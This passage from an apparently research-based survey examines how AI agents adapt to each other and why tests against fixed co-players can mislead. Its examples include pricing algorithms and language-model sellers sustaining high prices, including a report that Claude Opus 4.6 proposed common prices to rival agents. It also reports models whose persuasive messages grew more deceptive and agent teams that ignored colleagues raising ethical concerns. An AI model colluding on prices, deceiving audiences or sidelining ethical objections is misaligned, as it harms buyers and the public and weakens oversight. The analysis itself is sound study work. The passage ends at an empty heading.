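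Zrnic and colleagues modelled a developer and a population, one of which updates once per period while the other updates many times. The faster side can get close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore faces a leader's problem and has to choose a policy knowing that the other will react.

They proved that, if the speeds differ enough, a developer who updates more slowly than the population ends up at the equilibrium in which the developer leads, while one who updates faster ends up at the equilibrium in which the population leads. The proof requires some smoothness conditions and assumes that people eventually do as well as they could have done with any fixed behaviour, given the developer's reactions. If people continue adjusting from where they left off and their losses have enough curvature, the developer leads even when people make only a fixed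 number of updates per period.

Sometimes both sides do better when the population leads. Suppose a bank predicts each applicant's outcome by multiplying a reported score by a weight θ. True scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome equals the true score. All applicants can inflate their scores by the same amount μ, up to 2. Each wants a high prediction, while the bank wants a small squared error. For a given μ, the bank's best weight is 1/(1 + μ²), and inflation raises each prediction by μθ.

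| | Bank leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of scores, μ | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the score, θ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Applicants' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bank's loss (half the squared error) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the bank leads, applicants inflate their scores as much as they can whenever the score has positive weight, so the bank gives it little weight. When the applicants lead, they stop at 1 because they know that more inflation will lower the weight. The score is then more useful to the bank, and the applicants gain more with half the inflation. The example is artificial, because a real bank could correct for uniform inflation by subtracting a constant from every prediction.

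Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, in a setting where only people whose true label is "no" can alter their features. Neither side does worse when the population leads, whatever the original data. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better when at least half the population could alter their features and could alter them by a large amount. When the possible changes were smaller, it made no difference who led.

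These results treat the population as a single player. One applicant among thousands barely affects the bank's weight, so she gains by inflating her score to the limit. If all applicants do this, the outcome is the same as when the bank leads. A population can therefore lead only if its members coordinate, as the drivers who logged off together did, or if it has only a few large members.

### Holding a policy still

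Designers can also create timescale separation. In two-timescale learning, one agent makes much smaller or less frequent updates than another, so the slow agent faces an opponent that has nearly finished adjusting. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) instead has all agents hold their policies fixed during the same periods.

Q-learning estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state from experience. It works if the other agents' policies are constant, but agents that all use it at once can keep cycling through policies. Arslan and Yüksel therefore divide time into long phases. During each phase, every agent keeps the same policy apart from occasional random experiments, so each faces an ordinary decision problem and can learn its best response. At the end of the phase, an agent that could do better keeps its old policy with some fixed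 probability and otherwise switches to one close to its best response.

This reluctance to switch helps stop agents from all reacting at once. Suppose two robots are blocking each other in one of two corridors, and each learns during the phase that the other corridor is free. If both always switched, they would block each other again in the next phase. If each stays put with probability ½, there is an even chance that only one moves, which clears the blockage.

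Arslan and Yüksel proved that, after enough sufficiently long phases, the agents will be at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. The agents do not need to know that the others exist. However, the theorem does not give the required phase length, and the equilibrium may be poor.

It also covers only weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any combination of policies can reach an equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, with one agent switching at a time. Games in which all agents share the same objective qualify, as do potential games. A penalty kick does not, because either the goalkeeper or the kicker always wants to switch sides. Longer phases would slow this switching but not end it.

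Keeping all agents on the same update schedule may be impractical. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) analyses agents that update at different times but still keep each policy for a long time.

A single learner can use the same idea when it can't control its opponent. Suppose it compares its two actions against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If it defects for one round after a run of cooperation, it earns 5 instead of 3, so defection looks better. If it holds each action for ten rounds, defection earns 5 once and 1 nine times, an average of 1.4. Switching back to cooperation then earns 0 once and 3 nine times, an average of 2.7. The longer trial ranks the actions correctly because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round.

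Arora and colleagues turned this into a general method. They take any standard learning algorithm and make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, then give it only the average result of the block. If the opponent remembers m rounds and τ is larger than m, only the first m rounds of each block still reflect earlier actions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's policy regret over T rounds is at most

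$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

where R(J) is the original algorithm's limit on external regret over J decisions. The middle term is the cost of the rounds that reflect earlier actions, and longer blocks reduce it. But longer blocks also leave the learner with fewer decisions to learn from, which raises the first term.

For a learner choosing from a fixed list of actions, the best balance makes regret grow roughly with T<sup>2/3</sup>, rather than with the square root of T as for ordinary external regret. The learner therefore needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to cut its average regret to a tenth, compared with 100 times as many for external regret. It does not need to know the memory length m in advance, but the guarantee weakens as m grows.

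The method fails against an opponent that never forgets the learner's first action, because that action affects every later block, no matter how long the block is.

### Conditions for approximate validity

A fixed test stays approximately valid for longer if co-players adapt slowly, the change in policy is small, the agents have little effect on each other's results, or few people adopt the policy. The first condition lowers r, and the other three lower Δ. The window is roughly δ/(rΔ), so one condition can make up for another. For example, a test can stay valid for a long time even among fast co-players if their reactions barely affect the results. Each condition can seem to hold when it does not.

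| Condition | A check | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow co-players | Measure how fast the gap grows after release and compare it with the retesting cycle | Ride-hailing drivers who anticipate how the pricing algorithm will react |
| Small change | Compare the measured gain with the error bound for a change of that size | Drivers who all avoid a road once the forecast chance of a jam reaches 50 per cent |
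| Weak coupling | Introduce the policy in some areas and measure the total effect on everyone else there | A car that delays each of 2,000 others by only a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total |
| Few adopters | Compare whole populations at different levels of uptake | Two firms that share a hiring algorithm and are the only employers |

A developer has to judge the size of a change by how people are likely to react as well as by how much it alters the outcome, as with the modest interest rate changes that Leeper and Zha studied.

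Whether frequently updated AI agents meet these conditions depends partly on who their co-players are. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI developers can make changes in days that might take an organisation months, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years. AI developers therefore usually adapt faster than people and institutions. Fixed tests may stay valid between updates, but people may also learn to anticipate the updates.

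*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) describes one of the fastest cycles. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trains its coding model on the reactions of real users because simulated users would introduce errors. It can produce a new version every five hours, or nearly a hundred within the 2.9-week window calculated above.

Each version may differ only slightly from the last, but a hundred small changes can add up to a large one. Testing each version only against its predecessor could miss the total change, just as each of the theatre's cuts looked like an improvement. But a coding assistant that works for one person on a private project has little effect on other agents. Frequent updates alone do not make its fixed tests unreliable, and the five-hour cycle doesn't show how fast its users react.

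AI agents can also adapt without any update to their weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, the type of system behind today's language models, against a varied set of co-players. The agents learned to find a best response to their co-player within a single episode. The researchers did not have to separate fast learners from slow ones during training.

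If co-players learn within an episode, counting software releases would badly underestimate how fast they adapt. But a test that uses frozen copies of them can still include this adaptation, because the copies follow the same learning rule. The test episodes only have to be long enough for the learning to happen.

Checking the other conditions requires some knowledge of the co-players. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can count the adopters and schedule updates in phases, as Arslan and Yüksel propose. On the open internet, an organisation's agents may meet unknown counterparties whose numbers and update schedules it cannot observe. If many of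 them run on the same supplier's model, a single update could change them all on the same day, and earlier measurements of the gap would have given no warning.

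## Where does mutual adaptation lead? Convergence, cycles and several equilibria

A developer who knows how fast other agents adapt can tell when a test against fixed co-players will stop being valid, but not what behaviour will replace the old one. If the agents settle at a single equilibrium, the developer can wait until they reach it and test again. If they never settle, each new test measures behaviour under conditions that will soon change. If there are several equilibria, a test can be accurate about one while the deployed agents end up at another.

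### Learners that settle alone but not together

Suppose several navigation apps forecast the delay on a bridge. Without forecasts, the delay would be 60 minutes. Each minute of delay that an app forecasts keeps some of its users away, which shortens the actual delay by 0.2 minutes. Every night, each app takes the delay it measured that day as its next forecast. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the delay without forecasts, λ the influence of each app and n the number of apps. If all the apps start with the same forecast θ, the next one is

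$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta_0 - n\lambda\theta$$

An accurate forecast exists for any number of apps. It is θ* = θ<sub>0</sub>/(1 + nλ), and subtracting it from both sides gives

$$\theta_{\text{next}} - \theta^* = -n\lambda\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The error therefore changes sign every night and shrinks only if nλ is below 1. The table shows the results for a first forecast of 40 minutes.

| Apps | nλ | Accurate forecast | Forecasts on the first five days |
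|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 40, 52, 49.6, 50.1, 50.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 40, 28, 37.6, 29.9, 36.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 30 | 40, 20, 40, 20, 40 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 27.3 | 40, 12, 45.6, 5.3, 53.7 |

Four apps settle slowly, while six overshoot by more each day. Since a delay can't be negative, the six end up alternating between forecasts of 0 and 60 minutes and are wrong by an hour every day.

Yet each of the six apps would pass a test on its own, because the instability appears only when all six can adjust their forecasts. If the other five kept forecasting 40 minutes, the tested app's forecast would go from 40 to 12, then 17.6, then 16.5, and settle at 16.7.

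Whether the forecasts settle also depends on how the apps update them. If the apps took turns, each refitting to the latest delay while the others waited, their forecasts would settle however many apps there were. If they instead all moved only halfway towards the latest delay each night, six apps would forecast 40, 26 and 27.4 on the first three days, and the third forecast would be almost exactly right. But half steps only raise the limit on the number of apps, and 16 apps taking them would overshoot again.

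Real learners differ in how strongly they affect each other. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) records these influences in a matrix, with an entry for each learner's effect on itself and on every other learner. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks with each pass through the network. For the apps, the spectral radius is nλ.

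### From convergence to chaos

The bridge example simplifies a model of competing forecasters, such as hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) give each fund an influence λ<sub>i</sub>, which could represent its capital. Each fund predicts the price as a weighted sum of several features, such as economic indicators. After each round, it shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, and its learning rate determines the size of the shift.

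They proved that, for any set of influences, the funds converge to the performatively stable point if their learning rates are small enough. The proof also requires some technical conditions and that each fund start with some weight on every feature.

They also proved that, for any fixed learning rate shared by all the funds, the system instead becomes chaotic once their collective influence, the sum of the λ<sub>i</sub>, is large enough. In this sense of chaos, called Li–Yorke chaos, there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together again and again, but always separate afterwards. Knowing almost exactly where the funds are today then doesn't help predict where they will be much later.

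In one of their simulations with two features, the stable weight on one feature is 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.05. When collective influence is 14, both the weight and the prediction error vary chaotically. The formula behind the simulation implies that nearby models stop converging to the stable point when collective influence exceeds about 8.5. Halving the learning rate raises that limit to about 18, but enough new entrants can still destabilise the funds, however cautious they are.

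This model has a unique stable point, which is also performatively optimal, but the funds fail because they cannot reach it. The theatre that kept cutting its season had the opposite problem, because its retraining converged smoothly to the worst possible result.

The theorems cover a narrow class of systems. All the funds predict the same outcome using non-negative weights that sum to one, and they measure squared error. Each fund's influence on the outcome is linear and pushes it away from the fund's own prediction. The features don't change in response to the predictions. The chaos result also requires exactly two features and one particular learning algorithm, and its proof considers funds that all start with the same model. Piliouras and Yu leave open whether other algorithms and other kinds of influence have a similar threshold. They didn't test the model on market data, so the theorems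 show that competent learners can destabilise each other, but not that any real market is near the threshold.

### Equilibrium selection risk

The forecasters had only one equilibrium to find. When there are several, agents may settle quickly and still end up in a bad one. The set of starting points from which adaptation leads to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Trivedi and colleagues point out that deploying a powerful system can move a society from one basin to another, because it changes the available options and which adaptations pay off. They define equilibrium selection risk as the resulting loss of welfare:

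$$\text{ESR} = W(E_{\text{old}}) - W(E_{\text{new}})$$

W could be everyone's total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off person, and the same move may lower one and raise the other. The risk is negative if deployment leads to a better equilibrium.

They also make the stronger claim that a perfectly aligned system can tip a society into a worse equilibrium even though none of its individual actions is misaligned. They cite research on tipping points but give no theorem or experiment to support it. A small example can at least show whether this is possible.

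Suppose 80 of a village's 100 farmers share a canal, and the other 20 live too far away and use wells. A farmer on the canal earns 10,000 × s a year, where s is the share of all farmers who help maintain it. A farmer with a well earns 4,000. An AI assistant then helps farmers manage wells, which raises the income from a well to 6,000. Later, a flood forces 30 canal farmers to use wells for a season.

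| Stage | Farmers on the canal | Income with canal | Income with well | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 80 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Assistant introduced, nobody switches | 80 | 8 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Just after the flood | 50 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Farmers finish adapting | 0 | – | 6 | 6.0 |
| Village withdraws the assistant | 0 | – | 4 | 4.0 |

Without the assistant, the 30 farmers would have gone back to the canal after the flood, because it still paid 5 thousand and a well only 4 thousand. With the assistant, wells pay better than the canal, so the remaining canal farmers leave too. Average income falls from 7.2 thousand to 6 thousand, and this loss of 1.2 thousand per farmer is the equilibrium selection risk.

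A test before the flood would have shown average income rising and nobody losing, because for any fixed division of farmers between canal and wells, the assistant raises some incomes and lowers none. It did its damage by shrinking the canal's basin of attraction. A shock had to drive away half of the canal farmers to tip the village over to wells before the assistant was introduced, but only a quarter afterwards.

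So the claim is true if alignment means that the assistant does what its specification requires and harms nobody, given how others behave. It is false if the specification covers the village's income after everyone has responded, including when there are floods, because releasing the assistant then violates the specification. Trivedi and colleagues describe a system aligned with its specification, "values included", but don't say which of these they mean. The example also needed two equilibria and a large shock, since without the flood the assistant would have been an improvement.

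Their warning that such a move may be hard to reverse applies to the village. Withdrawing the assistant makes things worse, because no farmer gains by returning alone to an abandoned canal, and more than 40 would have to go back together. Trivedi and colleagues write that real societies may also get stuck because of network effects, infrastructure and habit.

### Incompatible conventions in Diplomacy

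Experiments in 2021 with the board game Diplomacy gave evidence that AI agents trained in the same way can settle into different equilibria. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. A player often needs another's help, but an order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack. The "no-press" version forbids discussion, so players must rely on shared conventions about who helps whom and where.

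In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, against copies of itself and without records of human games. In a two-player version, it scored 87 per cent over 26 games against leading human players. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds.

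With seven players it does matter. The researchers put one agent among six copies of another and recorded the single agent's share of the score. If the two agents were equally skilled, that share would be one-seventh (14.3 per cent). SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games. The "human-start" agent trained by a method similar to DORA's but started from a model of human play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score (%) |
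|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3 |
| SearchBot | Human-start | 0.5 |
| DORA | Human-start | 2.2 |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2 |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5 |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2 |

SearchBot looks hopeless when tested only among copies of DORA, while DORA looks slightly below average when tested among SearchBots. Neither test ranks the agents in general, because an agent's score depends on whose conventions the other six players follow. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed did badly when playing with each other.

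Bakhtin and colleagues read these results as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. Another explanation is that DORA never reached an equilibrium and played badly in positions that had never arisen in games against its own copies. This is plausible because, in the two-player game, a program trained to exploit the best agent beat it in about 90 per cent of games, even though that agent was stronger than leading humans. Both explanations may be partly right. All the agents also had fixed policies during the comparisons, so the experiments show where separate training runs ended, not what would happen if the seven players kept adapting to each other. The researchers also did not try more even mixtures, such as three against four, which might have shown when one convention starts to beat the other.

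The remedy came a year later. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, anchored self-play to human games. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as if each player maximised

$$u(\pi) - c\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where u is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy that imitates human players, and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π departs from it. A large c keeps play close to human habits, and c = 0 gives ordinary self-play. In its planning, Diplodocus treats the players as a mixture of types with different values of c, but it chooses its own moves with a low c. It therefore expects others to follow human conventions while it plays to win.

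In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous people, two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 per cent, and DORA scored 13 per cent. Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 or 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be chance. The researchers caution that the results do not show Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

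Training an agent on human data first was not enough to keep it compatible with human play. In a separate comparison among programs, an agent that began with human data but then trained without an anchor scored 15 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. Unanchored agents also became worse at predicting human moves as they trained.

A program trained to best-respond to a fixed imitation of human players scored 23 per cent in the tournament, which was not clearly different from Diplodocus's score. Treating the co-players as fixed worked fairly well here because one anonymous newcomer among six people can do little to change their conventions. The result is little evidence of what would happen if most of the players were programs.

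### What the five views predict

The Lucas critique predicts that people will change their behaviour to suit new rules. Its remedy is to predict the new behaviour from preferences, technology and constraints, which works only if these determine a single equilibrium. In the village they allow two, and which one it reaches depends on a flood. In Diplomacy, both runs of DORA had the same rules and the same aim, so an analyst who knew only these could not have predicted how either would play. Several equilibria therefore strengthen the critique's warning that behaviour will change, but make the new behaviour harder to predict.

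According to the composition argument, agents settle on an outcome that is worse for everybody. The clearest evidence comes from Rapoport and colleagues, whose players converged on the costly routes in Braess's network. With the bridge apps, a good equilibrium can still exist after widespread adoption but become unreachable.

Supporters of the learning argument expect some groups never to settle, and their best support is Piliouras and Yu's chaos theorem. But that theorem applies when collective influence is strong, and the companion theorem on small learning rates supports continued retraining. Where influence is too strong for plain retraining, averaging past rounds can help, as it did for Farina and Perdomo's traffic forecaster. With averaging, the six bridge apps would forecast 40, 12, 28.8, 27.7 and 27.5 in successive rounds, approaching the accurate value. But retraining does not show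 whether an equilibrium is good or bad. An assistant refitted to the village's records after the flood would find, correctly, that wells are now a better choice than the canal.

People who propose changing the objective predict that adaptation will lead to good outcomes if the incentives are well chosen. In Piliouras and Yu's model, good incentives are not enough on their own. The funds share a potential whose lowest point is the best outcome, but large simultaneous steps still produce chaos. Diplodocus gives the prediction more support, because adding one term to the objective was enough to steer self-play towards conventions that people already used. That term depends on records of past human play, so it would need updating if people changed their conventions in response to the programs.

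## What AI agents do when they adapt to each other

Some experiments with pricing programs let the agents keep adapting to each other, whereas the Diplomacy comparisons used programs that had stopped learning. Some of the pricing programs adapt through training, while language models adapt by reading a growing record of the other agents' actions. In each experiment, it matters whether this adaptation caused the harm or the harm would also have appeared with fixed co-players.

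### Pricing algorithms that learn together

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. In the standard version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If each seller maximized only its current profit, the equilibrium price would be 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. The programs settled between these two prices, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to keep prices high.

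The proxy here is one seller's profit. That may be all the seller wants, but a regulator or an online marketplace operator also cares about what buyers pay. Trivedi and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where collusion emerged because algorithms learned against each other.

A re-matching test supports that explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and then switched learning off. They measured prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index was 0.669 (a price of about 1.78) for programs that had trained together, but fell to 0.134 (about 1.53) when the same programs were paired with programs from other training runs.

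All the programs had trained in the same way and were frozen in both comparisons. The only difference was whether the two sellers had learned together, so most of the price increase came from their adaptation to each other. A developer would have seen the increase by testing a finished program against its training partner, even though that partner was also frozen, but not by testing it against a program it hadn't trained with.

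Calvano and colleagues had also paired their programs with new partners, but let them keep learning. The sellers' profit gain fell from 85 per cent of the possible gain to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered as the partners adapted to each other.

### How far the result depends on the algorithm

Calvano and colleagues argued that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When they forced one program to lower its price for a single period, its rival also cut its price, and both then returned to their old prices. The forced cut was unprofitable. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by such a threat, because high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn.

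Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern but question what it means. The rival's price also dropped after a forced price rise, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But if a program had switched to the best policy against its frozen partner, which could mean deviating for more than one period, its profit would have risen by an average of 17.5 per cent. They conclude that high prices survived because the programs had never tried the profitable deviations. Calvano and colleagues' own checks were more favourable. About half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, and losses in the rest were usually small.

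The disagreement affects what to expect from better algorithms. If credible threats keep prices high, better learners could sustain high prices too, but if prices are high because the algorithms' learning is incomplete, better learners might compete and bring them down.

Evidence suggests that small changes to the algorithm can affect whether prices stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes experiments in which collusion disappeared when Q-learners explored enough. It adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in commercial pricing. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, high prices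 persist after Q-learners stop experimenting. It also gives a minimum probability that such prices emerge, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. The result is therefore not just an accident of a few simulations, but the proof covers only standard Q-learning.

The length of training is also in dispute. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behaviour took hundreds of thousands of price changes to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. 500,000 changes would take 57 years at one an hour but less than a year at one a minute. More training does not necessarily remove the effect. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs trained for 2 million steps, and in a single run of 10 million steps the index was still 0.642.

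In other markets, long training brings prices down. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended close to the competitive price, but pairs that learned only from their own profits often took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to get there. Someone who stopped the experiment after 2,000 periods could wrongly conclude that high prices would last. Two copies of one algorithm, UCB, were an exception and still charged close to the maximum price after 10 million periods.

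### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster because they do not have to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. The prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

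The models' weights stayed fixed, so all adaptation came through the market record and the notes. The researchers tried two versions of the prompt, and prices were above the competitive level with both. Prices were higher with the version that repeated the importance of profit than with the one that mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales, where they averaged 1.69. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that repeated the importance of profit. The average price was 1.79, although half of the prices were 1.72 or lower.

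Fish and colleagues also found evidence that the models kept prices high partly because they expected a rival to react. The researchers rewound runs to an earlier period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence of advice to avoid a price war. The model then charged substantially more than it had with its original notes. The models also tended to lower their prices after a competitor's cut and raise them after an increase.

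When the researchers paired the two versions of the prompt, the model with the first version charged less than it had against a copy of itself, and its competitor earned more. Behaviour therefore depends on the co-player. But both sellers could react in every pairing, so the experiment does not measure how much lower prices would have been if one seller had been unable to react.

More sellers can make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran ten simulations for each market size with an open DeepSeek model. Markets with two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, those with three took 208, and those with four took 542. Markets with five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds.

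Some simulations also let sellers communicate. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the AI testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in the company's Vending-Bench evaluation. The model later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". If someone reads the messages, an open proposal like this is easier to detect than two sellers silently following each other's prices.

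### What profit against a fixed rival leaves out

Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the only seller in a market. In all three runs, it came close to the best price within 100 periods. This showed that the model could find a profitable price, but not how it would treat a competitor.

Adding a competitor with a constant price does not solve the problem. Under this market's demand formula, a seller whose competitor always charges 1.47 earns most by also charging 1.47. If the competitor always charges 1.92, the best price is about 1.66, which earns a profit of 41 per period, compared with 34 for matching the competitor. A seller that maximises profit will therefore look competitive in both tests, since it matches the low price and undercuts the high one. Undercutting is safe because the competitor never reacts. If the competitor could react, the same seller, still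 seeking long-run profit, would have a reason not to undercut the high price.

Profit is also a poor guide when the competitor reacts. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one, the model sets a price every period and sees the full history, including the competitor's prices. In the other, it sees only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, chooses the probability of charging each price.

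| | New price every period, full history | New plan every 25 periods, summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share of profit against standard algorithms | 63% (one run against one algorithm) | 71–72% (average against each of four algorithms) |
| Buyers' share of the gains from trade when two copies compete | 15% | 95% |

Both versions look profitable against a standard algorithm. But when two copies of the same version compete, one version takes most of the gains from buyers, while the other leaves buyers nearly all of them. The second version earned its profit by undercutting algorithms that were still experimenting with higher prices. As the composition argument implies, that advantage disappears once both sellers use the same version.

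Bichler and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference by changing one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the competitor's price, or summarising the history, roughly halved the index. This suggests that the models sustain high prices partly by following each other's behaviour, although each version was run only five times and the results varied widely.

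High prices can also arise with a co-player whose policy is fixed, if that policy reacts. In one run, the model faced a fixed rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. The model began matching the rule's price in the third period, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. A test against fixed policies can therefore reveal the danger if those policies react as real competitors would, but a test against fixed prices cannot.

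### Competition for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) suggests that competition makes language models less honest. El and Zou trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members chose between two messages, and training reinforced the messages most of them preferred. The proxy was the share of the audience a model won, while the true objective was to win that share with accurate and harmless messages.

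The table shows results for a training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far the trained model's share exceeded 50 per cent against its untrained version, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in audience share | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented products | 2.3% | 2.6% |
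| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater by combining results from different methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the model with that sales gain had only a 5.7 per cent rise in deception. Harmful content still increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods.

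Neither the audience nor the opponent in the final comparison adapted. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 fixed characters, who did not learn to distrust a seller that had misled them. The opponent was the model as it was before training. El and Zou describe the danger as a race to the bottom, but no rival in their experiment responded to a dishonest message with a worse one.

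The divergence is therefore ordinary over-optimisation of a proxy, and a fixed test could detect it by checking accuracy as well as audience share, as the researchers did. Adaptation could make things better if deceived customers stopped buying, which would make honesty more profitable, or worse if rivals copied successful lies and forced honest sellers out.

### Teams of agents

AI agents can also behave differently because they divide a task among themselves. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting problems based on cases in which US authorities had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. The researchers scored each solution on a business goal, which served as the proxy, and on ethics, which was also part of the true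 objective.

On all 12 tasks, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this to be predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

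The software teams divided each project into parts, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole. In the consulting teams, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap in ethics varied by model. Teams running Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like those running Opus 4.1. The gap was much smaller on the consulting tasks with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies had lower ethics scores to begin with and also showed smaller gaps.

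The agents interacted but did not learn from one task to the next, and nobody trained them on each other's behaviour. The worse decisions came from dividing the work and from how agents treated each other's messages during a task. A developer could find the problem by testing the whole team with the agents' weights frozen, but not by testing one agent alone, so Shen and colleagues conclude that single-agent tests cannot certify a team. Their result supports the composition argument but not the claim that learning agents undermine their own tests.

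### Games against different opponents

Even when a model is tested against an opponent, its score in one game may reveal little about how it will do in another. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open language models in five games and repeated each one-round match 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B had the best average score, 49 out of 100, in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but was among the worst in Chicken. Granite 4.1 3B, a much smaller model, had the best score in Chicken but scored only 26 in the production game.

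In Chicken, each player can dare or give way. A player scores most by daring when the other gives way, but both score badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 per cent of its games and averaged 70 points, while the 3B version never dared and averaged 88. If every opponent gave way, the ranking would reverse. The average score used as a proxy for strategic skill therefore depends partly on which opponents the tester included.

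None of this required adaptation, because each match lasted one round between fixed models. In the production game, the researchers added adaptation by letting programs choose a new model for each of 300 rounds based on earlier results. Thompson sampling, a simple method, scored highest at 47. Two variants designed for changing opponents, which give more weight to recent results, scored 33 and 28. Mammadli and colleagues ran each pairing once, and their main comparison against fixed opponents leaves out both variants. The results therefore do not show whether the variants did badly because their opponents adapted or would have done badly anyway.

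### How much of the evidence isolates adaptation

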